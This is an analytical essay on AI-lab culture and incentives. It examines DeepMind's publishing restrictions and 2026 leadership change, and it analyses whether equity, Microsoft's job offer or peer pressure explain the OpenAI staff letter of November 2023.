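DeepMind also changed the approach to science it was best known for. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors within the past year. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* reports that Google confirmed they had moved to Gemini and to work on enzymes, nuclear fusion and genomics. Others had joined Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, or had left. Pushmeet Kohli, who runs the lab's AI for Science team, said its strategy for nine years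 had been "to focus on grand challenges" but had "evolved." The lab now also develops Gemini-based systems that can help scientists with many problems.

A more innocent explanation is that AlphaFold had largely accomplished what DeepMind built it to do and outside researchers were already carrying the work forward, as Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* points out. Fusion and genomics also sound a lot like DeepMind's old grand challenges. We would learn more about the lab's priorities from what share of AlphaFold's authors went to Gemini, and whether they asked to, than from the end of the team.

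Some independence survived for more than three years after the merger. Three sources told Reuters that teams under several senior leaders were unusually free to do research not directly connected to training Gemini (CTech, *Sergey Brin is pushing Google to go all in on Gemini*). This is the best sign in the public record of an old habit outlasting the merger. But powerful executives protected those teams, and Reuters did not report whether the teams had started at Brain or at DeepMind. The executives left in August 2026. If the teams keep their habits under a boss who wants Gemini to come first, that will be evidence that culture sustained their independence, but if they are all working on Gemini within a few months, their freedom probably came from the people above them.

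### The tighter rules on publishing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, after speaking to seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, that the lab was holding back research (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The lab had introduced a six-month embargo on some papers and required several approvals before publication, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). ITdaily adds that managers blocked some papers, including ones that contained sensitive information about Gemini or made it look worse than its competitors. They also blocked some papers about security flaws in other companies' models, to avoid seeming hostile. DeepMind replied that it still shared a great deal of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

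Brain's leader, Dean, abandoned the lab's best-known norm, open publication, two months before the merger. DeepMind had required more approvals than Brain, so its habit may have spread when its leaders took charge, but the timing counts against that explanation. Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* carries part of a Washington Post article about the February 2023 meeting where Dean announced the change. His department had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, and he told his staff that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. From then on, they could share their work only after Google had turned it into products.

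The new reviews also had a different purpose from DeepMind's old ones. The AlphaFold review had led to a more open release, whereas the 2025 reviews protected a product. DeepMind's scientists had waited for approval before, yet they found the new rules bad enough to complain to a newspaper, and the rules were a reason some of them left. DeepMind's existing procedures may have made the restrictions easier to enforce, but they don't explain why Google wanted the restrictions.

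Google's interests as an owner better explain the choice of papers. Google sells Gemini, so it has an obvious reason to suppress unflattering comparisons, and it had asked researchers for a positive tone as early as 2020. Its reluctance to publish rivals' security flaws is more surprising, since such papers could have helped Gemini compete, but a large company with many business partners may want fewer quarrels. Google was also slow to disclose risks when it was in a hurry to release a product. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. A six-page card followed three weeks later.

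But Google's ownership can't explain why OpenAI became more secretive too. FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* reported that both companies planned to share less in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had been "wrong" to share its research so openly, because AGI would be too powerful to give away. He may have meant it, but the belief also suited a company that had just found a profitable product. OpenAI had neither DeepMind's habits nor Google as its owner, so its change suggests a cause common to both companies, most likely the competition that ChatGPT set off.

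Counts of papers could test this, but the published counts aren't comparable. OpenAI's online archive listed 161 papers in spring 2023. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, a January 2026 analysis of how the company writes about ethics, collected 180 of its publications from 2015 to 2025. The small difference between these totals doesn't show that OpenAI almost stopped publishing, because the two lists include different kinds of documents. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) applied one method to work published by Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024. It counted Brain's work with DeepMind's only from April 2023, so the merger alone could have raised DeepMind's count.

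A lab's paper count also needs to be compared with the growth of the field. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found 1,206 papers at leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. A lab that published the same number in both years would have lost about 90% of its share without becoming more secretive.

Two broader studies do show a decline in openness. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which tracked models that anyone can download, found that models whose makers disclosed their training data fell from over 79 percent of downloads in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. The drop partly reflects what users chose to download, and the figures leave out closed models such as Gemini. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) found that disclosure of details about new models, such as their size and training hardware, peaked on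 every measure in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Ninety-five companies released their first model in 2023 alone, so newcomers with different habits could account for some of the later decline.

Competition best explains why Google began to hold papers back, and Google's commercial interests best explain which ones it blocked. Both explanations are structural. The cultural explanation, that DeepMind's habit spread to Brain, is the weakest. The staff clearly still believed in openness, but they had lost the power to act on it. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a researcher who told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general ..."

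A yearly count that followed the same researchers from 2019 onward would be a better test. Zeta Alpha's ranking of the most-cited papers of 2022, which Sifted reported, could be a starting point if someone repeated it for every year and counted Brain's authors separately.

### Hassabis's explanation of the lab's recovery

Hassabis gave his explanation for why the lab had sped up in a podcast interview, 20VC's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026). The Next Web summarized it as a merger of Brain's compute with DeepMind's research culture. If that were right, the merger would be a good example of culture speeding up a lab, because DeepMind's habits would have made better use of Brain's compute.

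That formula is The Next Web's wording, and Hassabis's answer was less simple. In a transcript of the interview, *Demis Hassabis*, he credits the lab with bringing together talent from around the company and pooling its computing resources to build the biggest models, "rather than having two or three versions around the company." He also mentions focus and pace, and compares the lab to a startup. The talent came from both labs, while the compute came from Google, which by his account in February had not had enough for two frontier projects.

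He has also traced the new pace to two traditions. In February he told Fortune that Google was recovering the "shipping culture" it had 10 to 15 years earlier. In April, according to The Next Web, he spoke of returning to "our startup or entrepreneurial roots" and shipping things quickly. But in the same April interview he recalled that in 2010 he and his co-founders had expected to need about 20 years to reach AGI, which doesn't suggest they were in a hurry to ship products. Releasing models quickly was new for DeepMind, and calling it a return to the past may have made it easier for staff to accept.

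The merged lab pooled its chips and raised its pace at the same time, so its results can't show how much each change contributed. Gemini 3 briefly overtook its competitors in November 2025, but Google was behind again within months. Crediting DeepMind's culture for the lead would require explaining what happened to that culture by the following spring. A change in what rivals were building, or in where Google had put its chips, is a more plausible explanation.

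### The change of leadership in August 2026

On August 5, 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was giving up daily management of the lab. Kavukcuoglu took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, not as chief executive. Dean left after 27 years at Google.

| | Before April 2023 | After the merger | From August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
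| Demis Hassabis | Head of DeepMind | Chief executive of the merged lab | Chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet |
| Jeff Dean | Head of Google's AI research | Chief scientist, without large teams | Co-founder of a new company |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | DeepMind executive | Research leader, later chief technology officer and Google's chief AI architect | Head of the lab |

Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, is a public benefit corporation, and Google is investing in it. His partners include Oriol Vinyals, a DeepMind vice president, and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Brain. According to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (Axios, 2026), Dean told The New York Times that the company might make decisions not in its "purist financial interests." Like Amodei in 2020, he seems to have concluded that the work he wanted to do needed a company with different obligations.

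The reshuffle changed less than the new titles suggest. The Information reported that Kavukcuoglu had already been running the lab day to day, and five people told Reuters that he had taken over model development more than a year earlier. In *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026), two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said that nobody had forced him out and that he had found little satisfaction in being a tech executive. Such sources might be expected to flatter an outgoing chief executive, but the gradual handover supports their account. Because the handover was gradual, comparing the lab just before and just after August 5 would reveal little about the effect of its leaders.

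Employees and Google disagree about what the change means. Engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and that the lab was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. Google also told Axios that the departures of Hassabis and Dean from their posts were unconnected, although it had announced them on the same day (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

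Most of the leaders may still live in London, as Google says, but Kavukcuoglu moved to Mountain View in 2025 and, according to Google, now has the final say on major decisions. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) described Google as concentrating its AI leadership there and reported its assurance that London remained an important hub. On August 6, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several nontechnical teams would move out of the lab and into Google's corporate structure. That is harder to reconcile with the promise of autonomy, although they also said that daily work would remain largely unchanged. Google declined to answer Reuters's questions about the structural changes.

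Control from California also doesn't mean that Brain's culture won, since Kavukcuoglu had spent 13 years at DeepMind. Within Google he has a reputation for caring more about commercial uses than other leaders do. Either his job changed him or Google chose him because he already thought that way, and we can't tell which from his career alone.

One of the staff transfers could become a better natural experiment than the merger. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that about 90 people who work on AI responsibility would move from DeepMind to the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at finding risks in new models. If its members stay and keep reviewing the same kinds of models, only their place in the company will have changed. Researchers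 could then compare how often the team raises objections, and how often Google acts on them, before and after the move to see how much the team's old norms still influence decisions under a new boss.

### Why the missed deadlines don't show a culture clash

Google said in May 2026 that it would release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and the model was still in testing at the start of August. These delays alone don't show that Brain and DeepMind clashed, though it would be easy to blame them on that, as people blamed national cultures for the troubles of Daimler and Chrysler.

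The people who worked on Gemini give other reasons. Three engineers told Nolan that Google had neglected coding. One of them said that in the summer of 2025 the company was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Reuters's sources blamed scarce chips, disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders, and bureaucracy. Axios heard that low morale was partly responsible. Staff were also protesting a Pentagon contract at the time. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve at coding, but declined to comment on the explanations Reuters had collected.

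None of these accounts describes a conflict between former Brain employees and former DeepMind employees. The quarrels among project leaders come closest, but leaders who share the same beliefs will still fight over scarce chips. The delay may have been sensible, since Google postponed the model by two months after internal tests showed it trailing rivals in coding and other areas.

The timing doesn't suggest a clash either. In Weber and Camerer's experiment, merged firms did worst immediately after the merger and recovered most of their speed within ten rounds. Google DeepMind took the lead two and a half years after its merger and fell behind again only after that. A late clash is possible, since old loyalties can resurface under pressure. But Dean and Vinyals, who came from opposite sides of the merger, led Gemini's technical work together and then chose to start a company together.

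The decisions that left coding short of resources in 2025 could provide better evidence of a clash. If most former Brain leaders had wanted to give coding more chips and most former DeepMind leaders had refused, or the other way around, the old cultures would be a plausible cause of the delay.

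## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023: equity and the Microsoft offer

In November 2023, three days after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, nearly all of the company's staff signed a letter threatening to leave. Many signers held stakes that investors were about to buy at a very high price, and Microsoft had just offered all the signers jobs. Believers in the power of culture often cite the letter because of its broad support and its appeal to OpenAI's mission, but these incentives make it harder to attribute the letter to culture alone.

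### Six days in November

On Friday, November 17, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI fired Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board, and he quit a few hours later. GeekWire, which read more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, reports that Microsoft's leaders heard the news only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. Despite its investment, Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board.

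By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. On Sunday Altman went back to OpenAI's offices to negotiate his return. The directors turned him down and made Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, interim chief executive. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team.

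The staff sent their letter on Monday, November 20. They told the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and accused them of saying that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission," according to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. They demanded that every director resign and that the board appoint two new independent directors, such as the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor, and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Otherwise they "may choose to resign" and join the Microsoft subsidiary, which they said had places for all of them, and they would do so "imminently."

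News outlets gave different totals because people kept signing all day. *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) reported more than 500 signatures on Monday morning. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reported more than 737 out of 770 employees, and ChannelNews' *Microsoft Matches Pay For All OpenAI Workers* quoted an OpenAI engineer's count of 743. The highest figure, 747, appeared in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, a Financial Times article that cited people with direct knowledge. It is also the only later count with a clear time, the end of Monday, so it is probably the closest to a final count. By that count, 97 percent of the staff would have signed and 23 people would not have, compared with about 32 non-signers by the lowest of the later counts.

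Shontell also understood that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft the letter. If so, the letter's language about the mission is weaker evidence of what the staff believed, because an investor who wanted Altman back would have had good reason to include it.

On Tuesday Altman and the directors agreed on a new board of Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had fired Altman. OpenAI announced the deal that night, and by Wednesday, November 22, Altman was back in charge. The staff did not get everything they had asked for, since D'Angelo stayed and neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back. But nobody carried out the threat, so we can't know how many of the 747 would have left.

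### Profit units and the $86 billion sale

Along with salaries, OpenAI gave its staff profit participation units, which entitled them to a share of its future profits. Sherwood News describes the units as similar to profits interests, a kind of equity-like pay. OpenAI had no profits to share, so staff could turn their units into money only through a tender offer, in which investors buy shares or similar interests from a private company's employees. Victor and Woo reported in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* that OpenAI had completed one earlier in 2023.

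OpenAI had tightened its cap on investors' returns since 2019. Altman said in 2021 that the multiple for new investors had fallen to single digits, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, which leaves unclear how the cap applied to employees. The pay-comparison site levels.fyi put the employees' limit at ten times a unit's original value. If that is right, units issued when investors valued the company at about $29 billion could have kept rising until it was worth roughly $290 billion, so recent hires still had good reason to care about the price. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in 2019 that she was not sure the investors' cap was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic." The cap did not hold back early employees for long either, since the stock of people who had joined in 2019 had grown more than 100-fold by a sale in October 2025, according to Moneywise.

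When the board fired Altman, staff were in the middle of a second sale of their units. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading the offer, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its value that spring. Shontell reported that the deal was due to close at the beginning of December, that the investors had not yet sent the money, and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the deal to happen, or expected a lower price.

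The sale went ahead after Altman returned. OpenAI gave staff until January 5, 2024, to decide whether to take part, HRKatha reported. The deal closed in February at the original $86 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024), though The New York Times gave the figure as $80 billion. Staff who thought Altman's return would save the sale were right, but this doesn't show how many signed the letter for that reason.

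### What Microsoft offered

OpenAI's staff had an unusually good alternative to staying. When Dario Amodei and his colleagues left in 2020, they gave up the supercomputer on which they had trained GPT-3. In 2023 OpenAI's staff could have gone to work for Microsoft, which owned the computers they used. Microsoft had provided OpenAI with custom-built supercomputers and cloud services and held a license to its technology, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Altman's team could probably have continued much of its work there.

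Microsoft's control of computing power also weakened the board. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would practically stop if Microsoft cut it off, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025. Microsoft did not need to threaten this. If it had given Altman's new team the chips it would otherwise have supplied to OpenAI, the directors would have been left with few staff and less computing power to run their models.

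Microsoft promised jobs before it publicly promised to match pay. On Sunday it committed to hiring any OpenAI staff who wanted to come. On Tuesday Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, wrote publicly that they would get a role that "matches your compensation," as The Hill's *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign* reported. He did not say whether that included their units. By then 747 people had signed the letter, so his post can't explain their signatures, although some of them may have heard about the plan privately.

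Microsoft's leaders were discussing the units. On Monday Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, texted Altman and Nadella that paying staff for their equity would take $25 billion, or $29 billion with the vested units of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director. The texts came out in Musk's lawsuit, and Siegler relays The Information's account of them in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*. In May 2026 Nadella testified that matching the staff's salaries, stock and expected equity would have cost Microsoft nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. That averages about $32 million for each of 770 people, but founders such as Brockman held far more than most employees, so the typical stake was probably much smaller.

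OpenAI researchers who disliked both the board and Microsoft had other options. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, offered to match their salaries, and Mustafa Suleyman invited them to join his startup, Inflection.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, testified in 2026 that Microsoft's involvement had "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats," according to California Insider. She had an interest in blaming an outside company for the board's defeat, but her point is hard to dispute. Microsoft also pressed more directly for Altman's return. Altman consulted the company's leaders about candidates for the new board, and Scott answered one name with "Strong strong no." Investors were also considering legal action. Given this outside pressure, the board's surrender doesn't show how much the staff could have achieved by themselves.

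### What one signature was worth

The following example, which uses invented holdings and probabilities, shows how far money could explain the staff letter. Suppose an employee holds units worth $3 million at the $86 billion valuation, and her salary would be the same wherever she works.

| Outcome | Assumed chances | Expected value of her units |
|---|---|---|
| Altman returns | 90% they keep their price, 10% they lose half of it | $2.85 million |
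| The board prevails and she stays | 20% they keep their price, 80% they fall to a tenth of it | $0.84 million |
| She moves to Microsoft | 60% Microsoft pays for them in full, 40% it matches only her salary | $1.80 million |

She would clearly prefer Altman to return. If he does not, she should go to Microsoft, which would leave her $1.05 million worse off than if he had come back. Without Microsoft's offer, that gap would have been $2.01 million. The offer nearly halved her financial incentive to want Altman back, but it made threatening to leave much safer for her.

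If the letter as a whole raised the chance of his return from 40 to 80 percent, it was worth $420,000 to her. But she controlled only her own signature. Suppose that it raised the chance by a tenth of a percentage point, which is generous for someone who signed late. Signing was then worth $1,050 to her, and it made financial sense only if it cost her less than that in worry, awkwardness and the risk that a victorious board would hold it against her. In general:

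stake needed = cost of signing ÷ (share of the stake at risk × change in the chance of Altman's return)

She risks 35 percent of her stake with Microsoft as the fallback, compared with 67 percent if her only option were to stay under the board.

| Cost of signing | Stake needed with Microsoft's offer | Stake needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $290,000 | $150,000 |
| $1,000 | $2.9 million | $1.5 million |
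| $10,000 | $29 million | $15 million |

Money alone could therefore explain why someone with a few hundred thousand dollars in units signed, provided that signing carried almost no risk. If signing felt like a $10,000 risk, money would explain only the signatures of the very rich. Joshua Achiam, who was already at OpenAI in early 2018, testified in 2026 that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar. But that was at 2026 prices, when investors valued the company at many times what they had in 2023.

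By Monday afternoon, signing probably carried little risk. Employees could sign without resigning, and they would not have to leave if the board gave in. Their numbers also protected them, because the board could not have punished 700 people without closing the company. Staying became less attractive as more people prepared to leave. OpenAI would still have been a good employer after losing 50 researchers, but losing 700 staff would have left it with little more than a name and some contracts. Even someone who thought the directors were right could expect to end up at Microsoft, and so had little reason not to sign. Some people may also have signed because colleagues pressed them to.

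The same reasoning makes the letter poor evidence about culture. If signing carried almost no risk, a small financial interest was enough to produce a signature, but so was a mild attachment to the mission or to Altman. The final count is therefore about equally likely under either explanation. The first hundred or so signatures would be better evidence, because those people signed before they knew that many others would. A list showing when each person signed and how many units they held would be much more informative than the total.

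### Staff as "superstakeholders"

The Harvard chapter makes a broader claim about the effects of paying staff in equity at a company with a social mission. It starts from what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift," the slow loss of a company's social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a responsible company and raise its profits by making it less responsible. A small shareholder may dislike the plan, but her few shares won't decide the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for it and accepts the offer. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate this and drop the costly commitments themselves.

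OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to prevent this by keeping power away from shareholders. The chapter argues that they guarded against the wrong people. An AI startup needs scarce researchers and enormous computing power. It can't afford to pay for all of this in cash, so it pays partly with claims on future profits. This turns employees and suppliers into what the chapter calls "superstakeholders," who want profit as much as shareholders do and can also cripple the company by leaving.

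On this account, equity changes what employees want. Someone who lives on a salary usually prefers a stable employer, because a risky strategy might cost her the job and its success would mostly enrich others, whereas someone with a large stake would share in the gains. AI researchers also have little to fear from a failure, since other companies are eager to hire them. The chapter concludes that OpenAI's staff used their leverage to defeat a board that had no duty to increase profits.

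The chapter says it "can only speculate" about what happened inside OpenAI. It also overstates the growth in employees' equity, saying that a rise in the company's value from $29 billion to $80 billion increased the equity's value by nearly 300 percent, when the increase is about 176 percent. The staff still had a lot of money at risk, and the model explains why shared beliefs might not stop them from protecting it. Hart and Zingales's small shareholder can vote for an outcome she dislikes because her vote hardly matters. An OpenAI employee who had doubts about Altman could have signed the letter for the same reason.

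It is less clear that the staff pulled OpenAI away from its mission. If the board had held out, most employees might have moved to Microsoft, which had a license to OpenAI's technology and, as Nadella said in court, a responsibility to its own shareholders. The nonprofit would have kept its principles but had almost no staff left to act on them. An employee who cared only about the mission could reasonably have preferred Altman's return. The chapter needs a case in which staff had to choose between a safer company and a more valuable one, but in November 2023 it was not obvious which choice was safer.

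Money alone also doesn't easily explain Sutskever's behavior. His vested stake was worth about $4 billion at the time, according to *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup* (Hemmadi, 2026), yet he helped lead the firing that put it at risk. He may not have foreseen the danger, and he signed the staff letter three days after the firing. But few people at OpenAI had more to lose, and he supported the firing until the company began to fall apart.

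A petition in 2026 may also count against the argument. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. If, as its name suggests, the petition called for slower or more careful progress, hundreds of people with valuable stock asked for something that might reduce the stock's value. However, signing it probably also carried little risk, and the 394 were a much smaller share of a company that had grown much larger.

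The argument should apply equally to Anthropic, which also pays its staff partly in stock. Its staff could now join the founders in overruling the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They haven't revolted, but as far as is publicly known, the trust has never done anything that threatened their wealth as much as firing the chief executive during a share sale would.

As a remedy, the chapter suggests paying staff in shares whose number depends on whether the company meets safety goals. This would also be a good experiment. If a lab did this for some teams and not others, and only the teams paid this way became more cautious, that would be strong evidence that pay drives behavior. The practical difficulty is that somebody has to measure safety, and some risks may not appear until years after the shares vest.

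### New hires, visa holders and the people who didn't sign

New hires should be a good test of whether money explains the letter, because many of them had no vested (fully earned) units. A later sale gives a rough idea of how many new hires there were. In December 2024, OpenAI let holders sell only units they had received more than two years earlier, and about 400 current and former employees were set to take part, according to Fortune (2024). If those 400 were everyone who qualified, at most 400 of the 770 people at OpenAI in November 2023 could have had units by December 2022, and at least 370 would have been there for less than a year. Even if all 23 non-signers were in this group, 94 percent of the newcomers would have signed.

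Some people who qualified may have declined to sell or sold everything earlier, so the number of newcomers could be lower. If 600 people had qualified, there would have been at least 170 newcomers, at least 86 percent of whom signed. Either way, many people who had only just joined OpenAI signed the letter.

Most of the newcomers probably had little or nothing to sell in the Thrive deal. Startup employees commonly vest nothing in their first year, and if OpenAI already had its two-year rule in 2023, they could not have taken part. The wish to cash out that winter therefore does not explain their signatures well. But they had unvested units. Someone who received $1 million in units at the spring valuation would have seen them rise to about $3 million on paper by November, and would have kept that gain only if the company survived or Microsoft compensated them for it. The superstakeholder argument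 can cover the newcomers if it counts money they hoped to earn as well as money they already had.

The newcomers are just as hard to explain by culture. They had spent less than a year at OpenAI, so colleagues had had little time to pass on the company's norms. They may have arrived already believing in its mission, or in Altman, but that would be selection rather than an effect of the company's culture.

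Staff on work visas had more reason to hesitate. A worker who loses a job on an H-1B, a common visa for engineers in the United States, generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Quitting on principle would have been a serious risk for them. Joining Microsoft, which has long sponsored such visas, would have been much less risky, though still more trouble than it was for a citizen. The published counts don't show how many signers held visas. But so few staff declined to sign that most visa holders must have signed, unless OpenAI employed hardly any. If there were 100 of them, for example, at least 77 signed. Their signing fits a conditional, low-risk threat better than a high-risk one.

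The press counts don't identify the people who did not sign, either. Some may have been on leave or traveling, and others may have supported the board or objected to the letter's tone. With only 23 people, a few absences could distort any pattern, but it would still be worth finding out what they had in common. If most of them held few units, that would support the money explanation, while a cluster of well-paid people from the safety teams would suggest that some staff put their beliefs ahead of money.

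### The exit agreements

In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. OpenAI could also exclude them from future tender offers, which would make their equity nearly worthless until they had another way to sell it. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Critics accused him of lying about that. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

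These agreements could have made carrying out the November 2023 threat to leave more expensive than it looked. An employee who moved to Microsoft might have had to choose between keeping her vested units and speaking freely about why she had left. Microsoft's promise to match her pay would then have mattered even more. But employees received the agreements when they left, and many may not have known the terms until they resigned. If so, the terms could hardly have influenced who signed the staff letter.

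They probably did influence what people said later. Anyone who left OpenAI between the letter and May 2024 could have risked a lot of money by publicly describing how colleagues collected the signatures or saying they had signed mainly for the money. Favorable accounts from people who left in those six months therefore deserve less weight than what the same people said once they were free to talk.

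## The OpenAI staff letter: pressure to sign and what signers later said

OpenAI's employees signed the staff letter by name, while the total was rising and news outlets were reporting it. Nearly all of them may have believed in Altman, or a much smaller group may have believed in him while the rest didn't want to stand out. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, thought the letter clearly amounted to a vote of no confidence. In a post that Reason (2023) quoted the next day, he wrote: "If 95% doesn't count as a vote of no confidence, what number would?" But unlike the signers, voters usually mark a secret ballot without knowing how others have voted.

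### How the signatures grew

Wired published the earliest count of signers, 490, which Slashdot's *Nearly 500 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit Unless Board Resigns* repeats. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reproduces a post in which the journalist Kara Swisher reported 505. Maginative updated its total three times on Monday, November 20, and The Irish Times reported the end-of-day figure.

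| Time of count | Signatures | Share of 770 staff | Share of remaining staff who signed since the last count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | 505 | 66% | |
| 11:45 a.m. | 650 | 84% | 55% |
| 2:11 p.m. | 700 | 91% | 42% |
| 6:58 p.m. | 737 | 96% | 53% |
| End of Monday | 747 | 97% | 30% |

Outlets reported several of these counts as "more than" a round number, so the last column is approximate. Engadget recorded more than 700 signatures at 2:33 p.m. Eastern time, which suggests that Maginative's times are Eastern too. In that case, 650 people had signed before 9 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Sutskever had told the staff only on Sunday night that Altman was not coming back, so most signers decided within about half a day, much of it overnight. The directors had by then said little more than that Altman had not been candid with them.

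Until early evening, about half of the remaining staff signed between each count and the next. If most of the holdouts had firmly supported the board, that share should have dropped sharply by the afternoon. They were more likely asleep, busy or waiting to see what their colleagues did, but the totals can't show how many were in each group. By the time anyone outside the company published a number, almost two-thirds of the staff had signed, including several executives. The published counts therefore don't cover the first hundred or so signatures, which would be the most revealing.

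### Calls, peer pressure and fear of retaliation

Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, testified in 2026 that she and other directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Her account of the calls is secondhand. An employee who took such a call had to consider that the caller might be their boss again within days, though it would also have been natural for two men who had just lost their positions to call people they had worked with for years.

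Employees also pressed one another. Over the weekend, staff urged Sutskever to change sides, people familiar with the situation told The Irish Times. Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior* quotes a December 2023 Washington Post article in which people described "intense peer pressure" to sign. Some of them had posted on Blind, an anonymous app that requires a work email address, so they probably worked at OpenAI. But people who resent pressure are more likely to post about it, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues felt the same way.

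Helen Toner, another director who voted to fire Altman, thought fear was one reason the staff had backed him. In May 2024 she told The TED AI Show that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, "in some cases outright lying," and that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter, as Fortune (2024) reported. She said the staff had heard that OpenAI would be destroyed unless he returned immediately, although she believed there were other options. Many were also afraid to oppose him, she said, because they had seen him retaliate against critics and expected him to do so again if he won.

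Toner lost her board seat as a result of the revolt, and she can more easily believe that the staff were frightened than that they thought she had blundered. Slashdot also quotes a Bloomberg report that, before the firing, employees with complaints about Altman approached directors warily for fear he would find out. Bloomberg's source was a person familiar with the directors' thinking, so the report may not be independent of Toner's account.

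Altman rejects this description of his character. At the 2026 trial, he disputed testimony that he was dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). The law firm that OpenAI's new board hired to investigate concluded in March 2024 that his behavior "did not mandate removal." Neither his testimony nor the firm's conclusion directly addresses whether employees were afraid to refuse to sign. They could have been afraid even if nobody threatened them, because they couldn't know how Altman would treat the few who hadn't signed if he returned.

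### How a small change can turn one signature into a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how a crowd can behave very differently from how most of its members would act on their own. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before the benefits of joining in outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts even if no one else has, and someone with a threshold of 50 waits until 50 others have acted.

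His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

Granovetter then changed one person's threshold from 1 to 2. The person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to act after seeing only one person do so, and the riot ends with one participant. The two crowds are almost identical in temperament, with average thresholds of 49.50 and 49.51, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

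In general, if F(n) is the number of people whose threshold is n or lower, the action spreads as long as

F(n) > n

and stops at the first n where F(n) = n. In the original crowd F(n) is always one more than n until everybody has joined. In the altered crowd F(1) is 1, so it stops there.
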